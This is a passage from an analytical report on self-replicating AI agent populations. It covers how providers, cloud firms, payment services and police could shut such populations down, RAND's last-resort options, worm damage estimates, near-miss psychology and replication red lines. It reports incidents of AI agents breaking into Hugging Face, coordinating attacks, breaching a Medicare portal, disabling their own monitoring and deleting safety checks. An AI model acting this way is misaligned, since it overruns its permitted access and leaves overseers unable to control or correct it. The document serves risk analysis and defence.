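Conditions on the open internet also favour the agents more than those inside a company. METR found the agents weakest where they could not improve through many small attempts with quick feedback. Inside a company, one failed attempt can start an investigation that ends the whole deployment. A population spread over thousands of machines can survive the loss of some copies, and if the survivors share notes, each loss gives them information. A company can also order all work on its machines to stop, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown once a population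 has spread across organisations.

METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In July 2026, agents from an internal OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's later investigation, gives a total of about 1,200 agents, 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents were on the open internet for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). OpenAI was in a position to stop them because they came from its own tests, but nobody would have the same control over copies of a public model.

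Hugging Face lost time in its defence when the commercial models it tried first unexpectedly refused to power the AI agents it wanted to use to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models' safeguards treated the attack data as an attempt at hacking. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face finished the job with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face now recommends keeping such a model ready.

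### Who could cut off what the copies need

An AI population can run open weights on rented computers, send its requests to a commercial model, or run open weights on hijacked devices. The table shows what each group of defenders could do in these cases.

| Defender | Open weights on rented computers | Commercial model | Open weights on hijacked devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Almost nothing once the weights are public | Close the accounts, which stops every copy that uses them | Almost nothing |
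| Cloud companies | Stop the machines | Stop any copies whose scaffold runs on a rented server | Stop only hijacked cloud servers |
| Payment services | Stop the copies once their reserves run out | The same, if the copies pay for themselves | Very little, since the copies pay no rent |
| Network operators | Filter recognisable traffic | Spot and block unusual traffic to model providers | Slow the spread and help find infected devices |
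| Device makers | Very little | Very little, unless the scaffold runs on hijacked devices | Close the flaw, if they can update devices remotely |
| Police | Seize servers and arrest an operator | The same, with account records as evidence | Arrest an operator, if there is one |

Model providers have the most direct control. Even criminals and spies tend to use commercial models, because these are the strongest and easiest to obtain. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) cites a suspected Chinese state group that ran an espionage campaign against about thirty targets through Anthropic's Claude Code. The group controlled the prompts and tools, but every request still passed through Anthropic and was recorded against an account. People can currently buy access under a pseudonym, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), but a provider can close an account even if it doesn't know who is behind it.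 If the agent cannot switch to another provider, all its copies would then stop working at once.

Public weights remove this control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes requiring AI agents to register each copy before it can obtain computing power, payments or data. Registration could not prevent anyone from copying an open model to hardware outside the system, as the paper acknowledges, but it would reduce what such copies could buy.

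Cloud companies can act against rented machines even when the weights are public. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) proposed making these companies legally liable, to give them a reason to look for rogue agents and switch off the systems those agents use. Others want them to verify customers' identities, as banks do. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that such checks suit the training of new models, which involves a few large customers and long jobs. Running an existing model produces many small, automated requests, and people can run open models without the big cloud companies.

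Barnett puts the weights of the strongest open models at about a terabyte, which is still far too large for most home devices. Cloud and hosting companies therefore have more influence over the most capable copies than over the most numerous ones.

Payment services can cut off the income and spending of copies that rent computing power. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest identity checks at financial services, online work platforms and cloud companies. Cryptocurrency makes payments harder to block because an agent can hold its own wallet, though the transactions often leave a public record that investigators can analyse. Identity checks have little effect on copies that run on stolen computing power.

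Network operators helped contain the old worms by filtering their traffic. AI agents that rely on a commercial model send it frequent requests, and *Signals in the Noise* describes infrastructure traces of this kind as the most promising way to detect agents for anyone with access to the data. Agents that carry their own model do not produce that traffic. If they spread through ordinary web connections, as Code Red did, they would be just as difficult to block.

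Device makers matter most when other companies can do little, because there is no ready substitute for an update sent directly to the devices, like Deutsche Telekom's patch against Mirai. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for monitoring or restricting consumer computers as far from ready, whereas controls on whole data centres need no new technology.

The police could seize servers, as they did with Emotet, but a population that needs no central server would leave them little to seize. Arresting the person who released it would not stop the existing copies, but it would prevent new versions, which may be the only way for a fixed population to overcome the defences. Investigators would first have to identify that person. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.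 Identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response.

### RAND's study of last-resort measures

Some researchers have considered what governments could do if other defences failed. The most detailed study is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation. The study assumes that an AI has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government, and it examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

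The first is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics below. One detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. The damage is very hard to predict. A windowless building with metal walls, for example, reduces the field inside to a tenth. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people depend on, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success could be met.

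A global internet shutdown would need the cooperation of many organisations in several countries. Vermeer thinks disabling the systems that route traffic and look up domain names might be temporarily feasible. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system are headquartered in US territory. But other servers store copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Physically disconnecting the whole internet would be impossible to do quickly enough to help, given more than 1,000 exchange points, some 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private and satellite links. Even a partial shutdown would disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services.

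The third response is to release other AI programs that hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. These would do less collateral damage if they worked, but they do not yet exist, and they could also get out of control. Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm, is a small precedent.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a globally distributed AI, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing the situation matters most. His pessimism about shutdown applies only to this extreme case, because his study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better wherever authorities can identify the targets.

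Against a replicator that cannot adapt, these measures would probably do more harm than good. Shutting down the internet would stop the copies from spreading but would not remove them, and it would interrupt patch delivery. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting such measures before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started.

### Optimistic and pessimistic readings

Barnett and colleagues describe a good and a bad case for an emergency shutdown. In the good case, the AI has reached only a few data centres, which authorities can easily find and switch off. In the bad case, many copies run on personal computers or a botnet, and finding them all may be effectively impossible.

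METR's findings inside the four companies support the optimistic view that defenders could shut an AI population down. So does the fact that most capable agents depend on commercial models or data-centre hardware. Pessimists reply that models improve quickly and that small ones may soon be good enough. Air and colleagues, like Zhou and Freeman, stress that scattered copies have no central off switch. *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that a replicating AI will keep improving while it resists shutdown.

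The Blaster worm had no off switch either, but owners and network operators acting separately suppressed it. An AI population that cannot adapt could decline in the same way on hijacked devices, though more slowly if the devices are hard to patch. The pessimistic conclusion that defenders could not shut the population down therefore holds only if the copies recover from what defenders do. Researchers have not settled whether people could stop agents that do recover. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to shut down a highly capable escaped AI as an open research question. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) reported that companies were building emergency brakes, but that researchers did not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

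Both readings also depend on how soon defenders act. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring AI companies to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and having the agency coordinate any containment. Such a rule could speed up the response when a company's own model escapes. It would help less with a public model that a stranger has modified and released, because the owners of the infected machines would probably be the first to notice.

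## How much damage a worm can do before it is stopped

A worm that defenders stop within a day can still cost billions of dollars. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studies this danger from worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. It excludes worms that can change their own code after release, so it covers fixed worms that people build with AI's help, not AI agents that copy themselves.

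### WannaCry and NotPetya

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, gave an attacker full control of a Windows computer without any action by the user. Microsoft had already released a patch, but many owners had not installed it.

WannaCry, which North Korea apparently released in May to raise money, used EternalBlue to break into computers, then encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours, doubling every 1.2 hours. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact a gibberish web address, and it stopped if the address responded. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address for a small fee, which stopped most of the damage. Some encryption continued, perhaps because network operators had blocked the address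 as suspicious, so copies on their networks could not reach it.

Every copy of WannaCry ran this check, and none could remove it. An AI agent might remove such a check, since some copies of the worm that Guan and colleagues built deleted a safety check from the code of new copies.

Russia released NotPetya against Ukraine in June. It displayed a ransom message, but victims had no way to recover their files. Columbia SIPA (2022) explains that NotPetya combined EternalBlue with a second tool, Mimikatz, which let it spread to computers without the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. Both tools were in the code from the start, so using the second was not adaptation. The worm spread only within networks, but it reached other countries through the networks of foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. At the shipping company Maersk, it got in through a single computer in Ukraine and came close to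 wiping all the company's data. One backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, which may make them the costliest cyberattacks ever. The attackers gained very little by comparison. WannaCry's ransom accounts received about $250,000.

### How researchers estimate the damage

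The NotPetya figure comes mainly from *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020). The paper adds up the losses that eight large companies outside Ukraine reported, which total $1.8 billion. It then compares the profits of these companies' customers with those of similar firms that none of the eight supplied. The customers lost a further $7.3 billion, about four times the direct loss. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

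This $9.1 billion total could be too high, because some of the lost sales went to rival firms or took place a few months later. It could also be too low, because it omits governments and all companies in Ukraine, which had about three quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti also made an estimate based on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that the worm had cost 0.5% of the country's GDP. Adjusting the cost per infection for the income of each affected country gave only $2.6 billion worldwide. They trust this result less, since nobody can check the minister's figure.

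The evidence on WannaCry is weaker. If each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, an estimated $17,000, the total would be about $4 billion. This is an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. A published study of English hospitals found losses of about £6 million, which suggests a global total of around $1 billion. But the British health department estimated £92 million, and scaling that up in proportion to the health service's budget would give $68 billion. The total therefore depends heavily on the starting figure and the scaling method.

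Damage figures for older worms are even less reliable. A widely used dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer lists $65 billion for SoBig, an email worm from 2003, and $67 billion for MyDoom, from 2004. Johansmeyer warns that he could find almost no information about how anyone had calculated these numbers. Where sources disagreed, he used the highest figure, because he wanted to show that cyber risk was lower than people thought even on high estimates. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

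Many of the largest damage estimates came from mi2g, a security consultancy that critics accused of exaggerating to attract attention. Its data imply that annual damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organisations found a 1.6-fold rise in losses. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were ten or more times too high. The infection counts for Code Red and Slammer are much better evidence than any dollar estimate of the damage they did.

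### A worst case of about $100 billion

WannaCry and NotPetya could have done much more harm with modest changes. WannaCry could have been released without the check that stopped it. NotPetya could have used EternalBlue to spread between networks as well as within them, and so reached the whole world. Either worm could have exploited a flaw that had no patch. These changes would all have been made before release, so neither worm would have needed to adapt.

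Halstead and Righetti extrapolate from the two outbreaks in three ways and compare the results with scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's.

| Method | Estimated damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Assumes no slowdown and no response |
| NotPetya costs the whole world 0.5% of GDP | $408 billion | Depends on the Ukrainian minister's claim |
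| NotPetya destroys 5% of the world's computers, at $500 each | $25 billion | Counts only replacement costs |
| Lloyd's scenarios for a worm that spreads by email | $85 billion to $193 billion | Does not explain some assumptions |

The third figure appears to be a mistake. Five per cent of two billion computers is 100 million, and replacing those at $500 each would cost $50 billion.

By the first method, the damage depends heavily on how early a fast worm is stopped. At WannaCry's growth rate, infections multiply by about 1.8 every hour, and after 13 hours the worm would have reached all of the roughly 400 million computers that could run it. In reality, it would have slowed as targets ran out and owners disconnected their machines. Damage would also have grown more slowly than infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work. In the Lloyd's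 scenarios, 30 to 73 million computers are infected, at a cost of about $2,600 to $2,800 each.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worm could have done around $100 billion of damage in 2017 in the worst case. Because security has improved since then, they consider this near the upper end of what is feasible today, and use $150 billion as a rough limit. An attacker could make a quick response less useful by having the worm spread quietly before it damages anything, though such a worm would be harder to write.

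### What experts and forecasters expected AI to change

WannaCry and NotPetya both depended on a tool that a leading intelligence agency had built. GovAI calls such a tool an "elite exploit". It gives an attacker administrator-level control or higher, requires no action by the victim and works on software that runs on more than 10 million systems. Halstead and Righetti argue that making one is much harder than the rest of the work on a destructive worm.

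Cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, answered a survey in two rounds. The first, in the summer of 2025, had 21 respondents, and the second, the following winter, had 17, of whom only four were experts. The respondents considered a scenario in which an AI model with public weights and no safeguards enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work.

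In this scenario, the median expert gave a 41% chance that a destructive worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, about 3.5 times the figure without further AI progress. The median superforecaster gave 15%, three times the figure without that progress. The median expert's estimate of expected damage from all such worms that year rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion.

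Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures of $15 billion and $10 billion implausible. Only two data-damaging worms since 2009 had caused at least $1 billion of damage, which implies an average on the order of $1 billion a year. They give more weight to a simple model that divides attackers into five groups, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each group, the chance of an attack in a year, p, is the chance that it is able to build the worm multiplied by the chance that at least one member is willing to release it. The expected damage from the first attack is then

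[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack.

The median estimates imply about a 4% chance of an attack each year if AI makes no further progress, with states accounting for nearly all of that risk. The AI scenario adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected annual damage.

The model may understate the effect of AI because it assumes that everyone in a group is equally able. The survey suggests that 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers work alone. If a quarter of them could make elite exploits, and 8% of those could complete a worm, at least 200 people could release one, and one of them might well be willing to. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate term for the number of attackers would probably have been better.

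Respondents disagreed most about states and organised groups. Halstead and Righetti gave a 4% chance that at least one experienced criminal or terrorist team would release a destructive worm if it could. The median estimate was 60% among experts and 90% among superforecasters. Some experts gave second-tier cyber powers such as North Korea a 1% to 5% chance of being able to make an elite exploit, while others gave them more than 50%. There were so few respondents that one or two different answers could have moved a median considerably.

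In the study's summary, the median expert expected AI to reach the 25% level in 2031 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029, although a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti say these forecasts, which were made before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, now look conservative. An earlier Claude model had produced two working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181. In another test, Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recent Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

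None of the exploits they reviewed met every part of their definition, and Mythos was not publicly available without safeguards when they wrote. They could not rule out that an equally capable public model without restrictions would reach the 25% level. A worm built that quickly would arrive before most owners had installed the patch, as Witty did in 2004.

### Peak size, duration and harm per copy

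The total harm from a population that does damage continuously is roughly

peak number of copies × effective duration × harm per copy per day.

If the population grows and then declines exponentially, the effective duration is one divided by the growth rate plus one divided by the decline rate. In the worked example from the population models, these rates are 0.4 and 0.25 a day, so the effective duration is 6.5 days regardless of the response lag. A longer lag increases the damage by raising the peak population.

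Adaptation mainly makes an outbreak last longer. If the copies in the example could get around each new defence well enough to stay at their peak for a year before declining, the total harm would be about 57 times as great. It would be greater still if they also reached new machines and raised the peak.

Wiping data is different because the owner suffers most of the loss only once. A copy that stays on a wiped machine for another month adds little harm, so the total depends on how many machines the worm ever reaches. Adaptation makes such a worm more harmful only if it leads to new victims. This is why WannaCry could do so much damage in seven hours, while the small number of remaining Slammer copies could survive for years doing little harm.

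The same outbreak would do far more damage if the copies wiped machines than if they only used their computing power. With a 20-day lag, the population in the worked example would infect about 43,000 machines in all. Wiping them would do about $730 million of damage, at NotPetya's cost of $17,000 per machine. If the copies only used computing power, worth $24 to $48 per machine per day at the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, the loss would be $5 million to $9 million. Cleaning the machines would cost more, about $15 million at the $350 each that Lloyd's assumes. A copy would have to run for one to two years to steal $17,000 of computing power.

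### What an AI replicator would add or lack

An AI agent could also wipe data if the person who released it wanted that. But someone who wanted to keep the agents running would do better to leave the host computers working, and the harm would then come from stolen computing power, fraud and data theft. Halstead and Righetti think botnets generally have less scope for economic damage than destructive worms, although flooding an important service with traffic could be expensive. They leave espionage out of their estimates because its political consequences are hard to price.

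Fraud could cost victims much more than the theft of computing power. Conficker's fake anti-virus software brought in an estimated $50 million to $100 million in less than a month, based on the number of buyers and the price. An AI agent could read the files on each machine and write to each victim individually, which a conventional worm cannot do. It is less certain that the agent would make money, since Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in METR's four-day tests.

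WannaCry could run on far more machines than an agent that carries a large model. Its small program ran on ordinary Windows computers, while the agent needs a powerful graphics processor or many cheap devices working together. Speed may limit the agent less. If suitable machines are easy to find, an agent that makes one attempt an hour and succeeds a third of the time doubles its numbers about every 2.4 hours, half as fast as WannaCry.

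A worm can also have more victims than copies, because an agent can damage or steal from a machine that is too weak to run it. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, the worm took full control of more machines than it copied itself to. A small population with access to important systems could therefore do more harm than a large one on television boxes.

An economic total would leave out some of that harm. According to Scientific American, researchers who built a prototype AI worm warned that water, energy, health care and transport all depend on networked computers. Halstead and Righetti do not count effects on health, even though NotPetya encrypted virtually every Windows computer in one group of Ukrainian hospitals.

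## Whether a suppressed outbreak would serve as a warning

A suppressed outbreak could still do some good if it led people to prepare for a worse one. Copies that cannot adapt would be convenient to face first. Thousands of owners would find something strange on their machines, so the outbreak would be hard to keep secret. Investigators who captured one copy would know which model and scaffold the others used. The world economy could also absorb the damage, even in Halstead and Righetti's worst case.

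Defenders would also get practice. Cloud companies would learn how to search for a weights file, and model providers would find out whom to call before closing thousands of accounts. The failed attempt to block the Srizbi botnet gave defenders this kind of practice before they faced Conficker, and it was useful even though Conficker's author kept changing tactics.

Whether the public and politicians would also learn from the outbreak depends on what it looked like. The essay *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that a convincing incident would show both impressive ability and clear misalignment, such as a model caught subverting security measures in a way that only an escape attempt could explain. A worm that a criminal released on purpose would not show clear misalignment, because its agents would be following instructions, and people might reasonably conclude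 that the problem was crime.

### Soares's doubts and the replies to them

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments would waste a warning. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he recalls advising people in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI policy. One goal was a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study them. Campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing", even though COVID had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. By Soares's account, only a handful of researchers wanted to do this work, often with public money. AI is the harder problem, because companies have enormous commercial reasons to continue and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

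He considers two replies. The first is that AI might need only small government interventions, a view he says he does not really understand. The second is that advisers who take the risk seriously will hold more senior posts by the next warning. He has some sympathy for the second reply, but doubts that good advisers have much influence.

Readers of the essay disputed his evidence. One listed threats that governments had responded to strongly, sometimes before any disaster, including the Year 2000 computer bug, asteroids and poorly guarded Soviet nuclear weapons. This reader thought the response depends on factors such as whether decision-makers feel personally at risk and whether a workable measure is available. Another thought, after following pandemic policy in Britain, that it was easy to influence. A third pointed out that campaigners for major legislation often expect to need six to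 ten years. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any government has solved, so success with the Year 2000 bug is little reassurance.

The verdict of "approximately nothing" now seems premature, because a US executive order paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025. But the order came five years after the pandemic began, and AI changes much faster than that.

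*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes the related objection that an event persuades only people who have prepared for it. Its author took ChatGPT as a warning after years of thinking about what such a system would imply. According to the essay, several earlier incidents failed as warnings partly because even experts could not agree on what was happening.

### What changed after the Morris worm

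Computer worms are a closer precedent than pandemics. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that reached perhaps 6,000 machines, around a tenth of the internet at the time, though both figures are rough guesses. The worm destroyed no data, but copies piled up on infected machines until some became unusable. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed it and circulated fixes within days. They relied largely on personal contacts, and some sites could not receive the fixes because they had disconnected from the network to protect themselves.

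Within about a month, the US Defense Department's research agency had arranged for Carnegie Mellon University to host the first computer emergency response team, later known as CERT/CC. Other organisations set up their own teams. Another worm in October 1989 showed how poorly these teams communicated, and in 1990 they founded an information-sharing forum that still exists.

Software improved much more slowly. The Morris worm got in partly through a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker take control of a program by sending it more data than it has reserved space for, which overwrites neighbouring memory. More than twelve years later, Code Red, Slammer, Blaster, Witty and Sasser all used flaws of this type. By then CERT/CC was publishing advisories about such flaws, but it could not make anyone install a patch.

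### What changed after Code Red and Nimda

Microsoft had a commercial reason to respond to the worms of 2001. Shortly after Nimda appeared, the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. On 15 January 2002, four months after Nimda, Bill Gates sent all employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. Microsoft then stopped most new work on Windows for about two months, while some 8,500 developers took security training and searched the code for flaws.

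Slammer appeared a year after the memo and infected some of Microsoft's own servers. Blaster followed seven months later, using a flaw that was present even in Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows released after the search. Sasser came in April 2004. Windows XP Service Pack 2, which turned the firewall on by default, reached users that August, almost three years after Nimda.

The worms led to reforms, although some might have happened anyway. Setting up an emergency team took weeks and changing a company's priorities took months, but changing the software on most people's computers took years. Computer owners changed their behavior least, and many were still slow to install the patch against Conficker.

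Defenders also had several outbreaks to learn from. If a fixed population of AI agents appeared only a year before an adaptive one, there might be time for new emergency teams and a memo like Gates's, but probably not for the equivalent of Service Pack 2.

### Experiments on near misses

Outbreaks that end well can also make people less careful. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University study near misses, events that avoid disaster largely by luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they gave students and NASA staff and contractors one of three versions of a story about a space mission, in which the manager's decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

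Dillon and Tinsley then had participants operate a simulated Mars rover. Participants could see estimates of how likely the wheels were to be damaged, and the students among them could earn money. Everyone received data on past failures, and one group also read about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, even though the calculated risk was no lower for them.

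The effect also appeared with more familiar hazards. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people who read about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance, even if they had a special interest in natural disasters. In a second study, which varied the stated probability of hurricane damage, information about near misses still made people less willing to evacuate.

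How people interpret a near miss strongly affects how they respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people made riskier choices when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but were encouraged to take precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. The scenarios involved hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that a harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, without changing their appetite for risk. They took fewer precautions than people who had heard of no near miss, or of one with obvious harm.

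These experiments mostly use imagined situations, and other evidence is mixed. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) tested 160 people who could lose real money. In each of 18 rounds, participants without insurance lost 18 units of currency, worth €14.40, if a wheel with 18 fields stopped on the losing field. A near miss was a stop next to that field. When participants valued the insurance individually, near misses made no significant difference. When they traded it with one another, buyers offered about a tenth more after a near miss, so they became more cautious.

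The participants in that experiment knew the exact odds, so they could learn nothing about the danger from a near miss. After an AI outbreak, nobody would know the odds of a worse one, so people would have more reason to treat the outcome as evidence.

*Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (Rosoff, Cui and John, 2013) also found that recalling a near miss led people to choose safer responses in a computer security experiment that described the options in terms of gains. In a second experiment, which described the options in terms of losses, people were most cautious after an actual loss of data, less so after a near miss, and least after a false alarm.

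Observations outside the laboratory also differ. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two 1996 hurricanes. South Carolina had evacuated people for the first, which struck North Carolina instead, but this had little influence on who evacuated for the second. *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says*, a 2016 Phys.org article, covers a study of American airlines that Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University led, with Dillon and Tinsley, using data from 1990 to 2007. The researchers found that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger.

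### The wrong lesson from an easy opponent

A suppressed outbreak would do real harm, and defenders would deserve some of the credit for ending it, so it is not quite a near miss in Dillon and Tinsley's sense. But defenders would also have been lucky that the copies could not adapt. They could easily overlook that luck, since they would remember the patches they installed and the servers they shut down, and they might then conclude that replicating AI is manageable.

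Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that defenders could suppress agents that adapt. The official then watches them suppress agents that do not. If defenders would have had a 95% chance of this success in a world where they could handle adaptive agents, and a 90% chance in a world where they could not, the official's confidence should rise only to about 51%. An official who missed the difference between the two kinds of agent might put the second figure at 30%, and would end up 76% confident. (These probabilities are only an illustration.)

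The size of the outbreak could mislead people in the same way. If the agents cooperate, as in the second model of Crawley and Tanaka, defenders who saw 50 copies disappear might credit their own work, when the main reason was that the population was below its critical size.

The experiments suggest that an outbreak with visible victims would be a better warning than one that quietly used spare computing power, though it would also do more harm. The danger of complacency would be greatest if defenders responded so well that the public hardly noticed the outbreak.

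### How people reacted to the incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents caused several real incidents, though none was a self-sustaining outbreak. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. These disclosures are useful because outsiders would probably never have discovered some of the cases, but most appeared months after the events.

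In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal with data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning stricter rules. This is some evidence against Soares's view, since a government took a fairly harmless incident seriously. But it had only begun to plan, and learning of the incident three months late would have been disastrous if the agents had still been spreading.

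The July incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face comes closest to replication. The agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems, where they shared vulnerabilities they had found and coordinated attacks on other organisations. Crawley and Tanaka count it as a case of agents recruiting AI systems that were already running, although OpenAI was in a position to stop them.

Specialists learned from the incident within months. METR investigated it, Hugging Face issued advice to other defenders, and Crawley and Tanaka cite it as one reason for developing their theory. Representative Ted Lieu's office also reacted fairly quickly, calling for a kill switch, but it is too early to know whether the political response will produce anything that would help against a spreading population of agents.

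Some incidents are hard to learn from because nobody understands them well enough. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation.

### What people would need to know about the outbreak

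A suppressed outbreak would teach the most if defenders detected it early, published an account of it and explained why it failed.

Early detection matters because evidence of the outbreak disappears as machines are patched and cleaned. If counting starts only after owners have begun patching, nobody can tell how fast the number of copies was growing or which measure reversed the growth. Researchers were already monitoring the internet when the Code Red worm appeared, so they know how slowly people patched against it. For AI agents, hosting companies and model providers would have to keep similar records and save some working copies of the agent before cleaning the machines.

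The published account should include attempts that did little damage. *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (Shrishak, 2023) criticises existing lists of AI incidents for relying on media reports, which mostly cover harm that has already happened. It proposes a reporting system modelled on aviation's, in which people can report near misses voluntarily, in confidence and without fear of punishment. A public summary could leave out names and details of the attack but give the number of copies, the dates and the effect of each countermeasure.

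Tinsley observes that many man-made disasters, if not most, follow near misses that organisations could have learned from. These warnings are easier to recognise after a disaster, because nobody keeps a list of the near misses that led to nothing. Explaining why an outbreak failed would help people judge its importance before the next one. But we can learn little about which defences work from the declines of Witty and of the last Slammer infections.

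With AI agents, investigators would need to find out whether the copies tried other methods after the first countermeasure, and whether any worked. They could then give a captured agent a newer model or a longer memory and release it on an isolated network with the same defences. If it recovered, they could tell the public that one change by its author would have kept the outbreak going.

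## Whether replication alone should count as a danger threshold

An organisation that decides in advance what counts as dangerous is less likely to misread a test result or a small outbreak. Since 2023, several groups have set such thresholds in their rules for advanced AI. Some treat copying alone as dangerous, some require other abilities as well, and two of the largest AI companies have given replication lower priority or removed it from their rules.

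### Red lines at copying

The strictest rule comes from the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which Chinese and Western scientists agreed in Beijing in March 2024 at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Under this rule, no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule expressly includes exact copies, so an agent can break it without adapting to anything. Read literally, the word "able" means the rule also covers a model that could copy itself but always refuses.

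The Beijing statement makes developers responsible for showing convincingly that their systems will not cross the line. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, the participants asked developers to demonstrate this to their national authorities.

The World Economic Forum (2025) also proposed a red line at unauthorised self-replication, but described it as a limit on behaviour, which a system crosses by copying itself without permission. In the laboratory experiments, researchers told agents to copy themselves, so the agents did not cross this line, but they demonstrated the ability that the Beijing statement rules out.

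### How Anthropic dropped its replication threshold

Neither set of red lines is binding. The AI companies' own frameworks are also largely voluntary, but they specify tests and consequences in more detail. Anthropic (2023) made "autonomous replication in the lab" one of two triggers for stricter safeguards in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. A model reached the trigger if its overall success rate on a set of tasks reached 50%, or could do so after further work costing less than 1% as much as its original training. The tasks covered basic abilities needed to gather resources and survive in the real world.

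Anthropic then had to protect the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them, and it committed to pausing training if its security was not ready. The tasks assumed that nobody would try to stop the model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this limited the risk significantly. A replicator that could not adapt might therefore have passed them.

Version 2.0, from 15 October 2024, replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint" that led to more testing and faster preparation. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, but had since concluded that these abilities, at the level it first considered, did not require the stricter safeguards.

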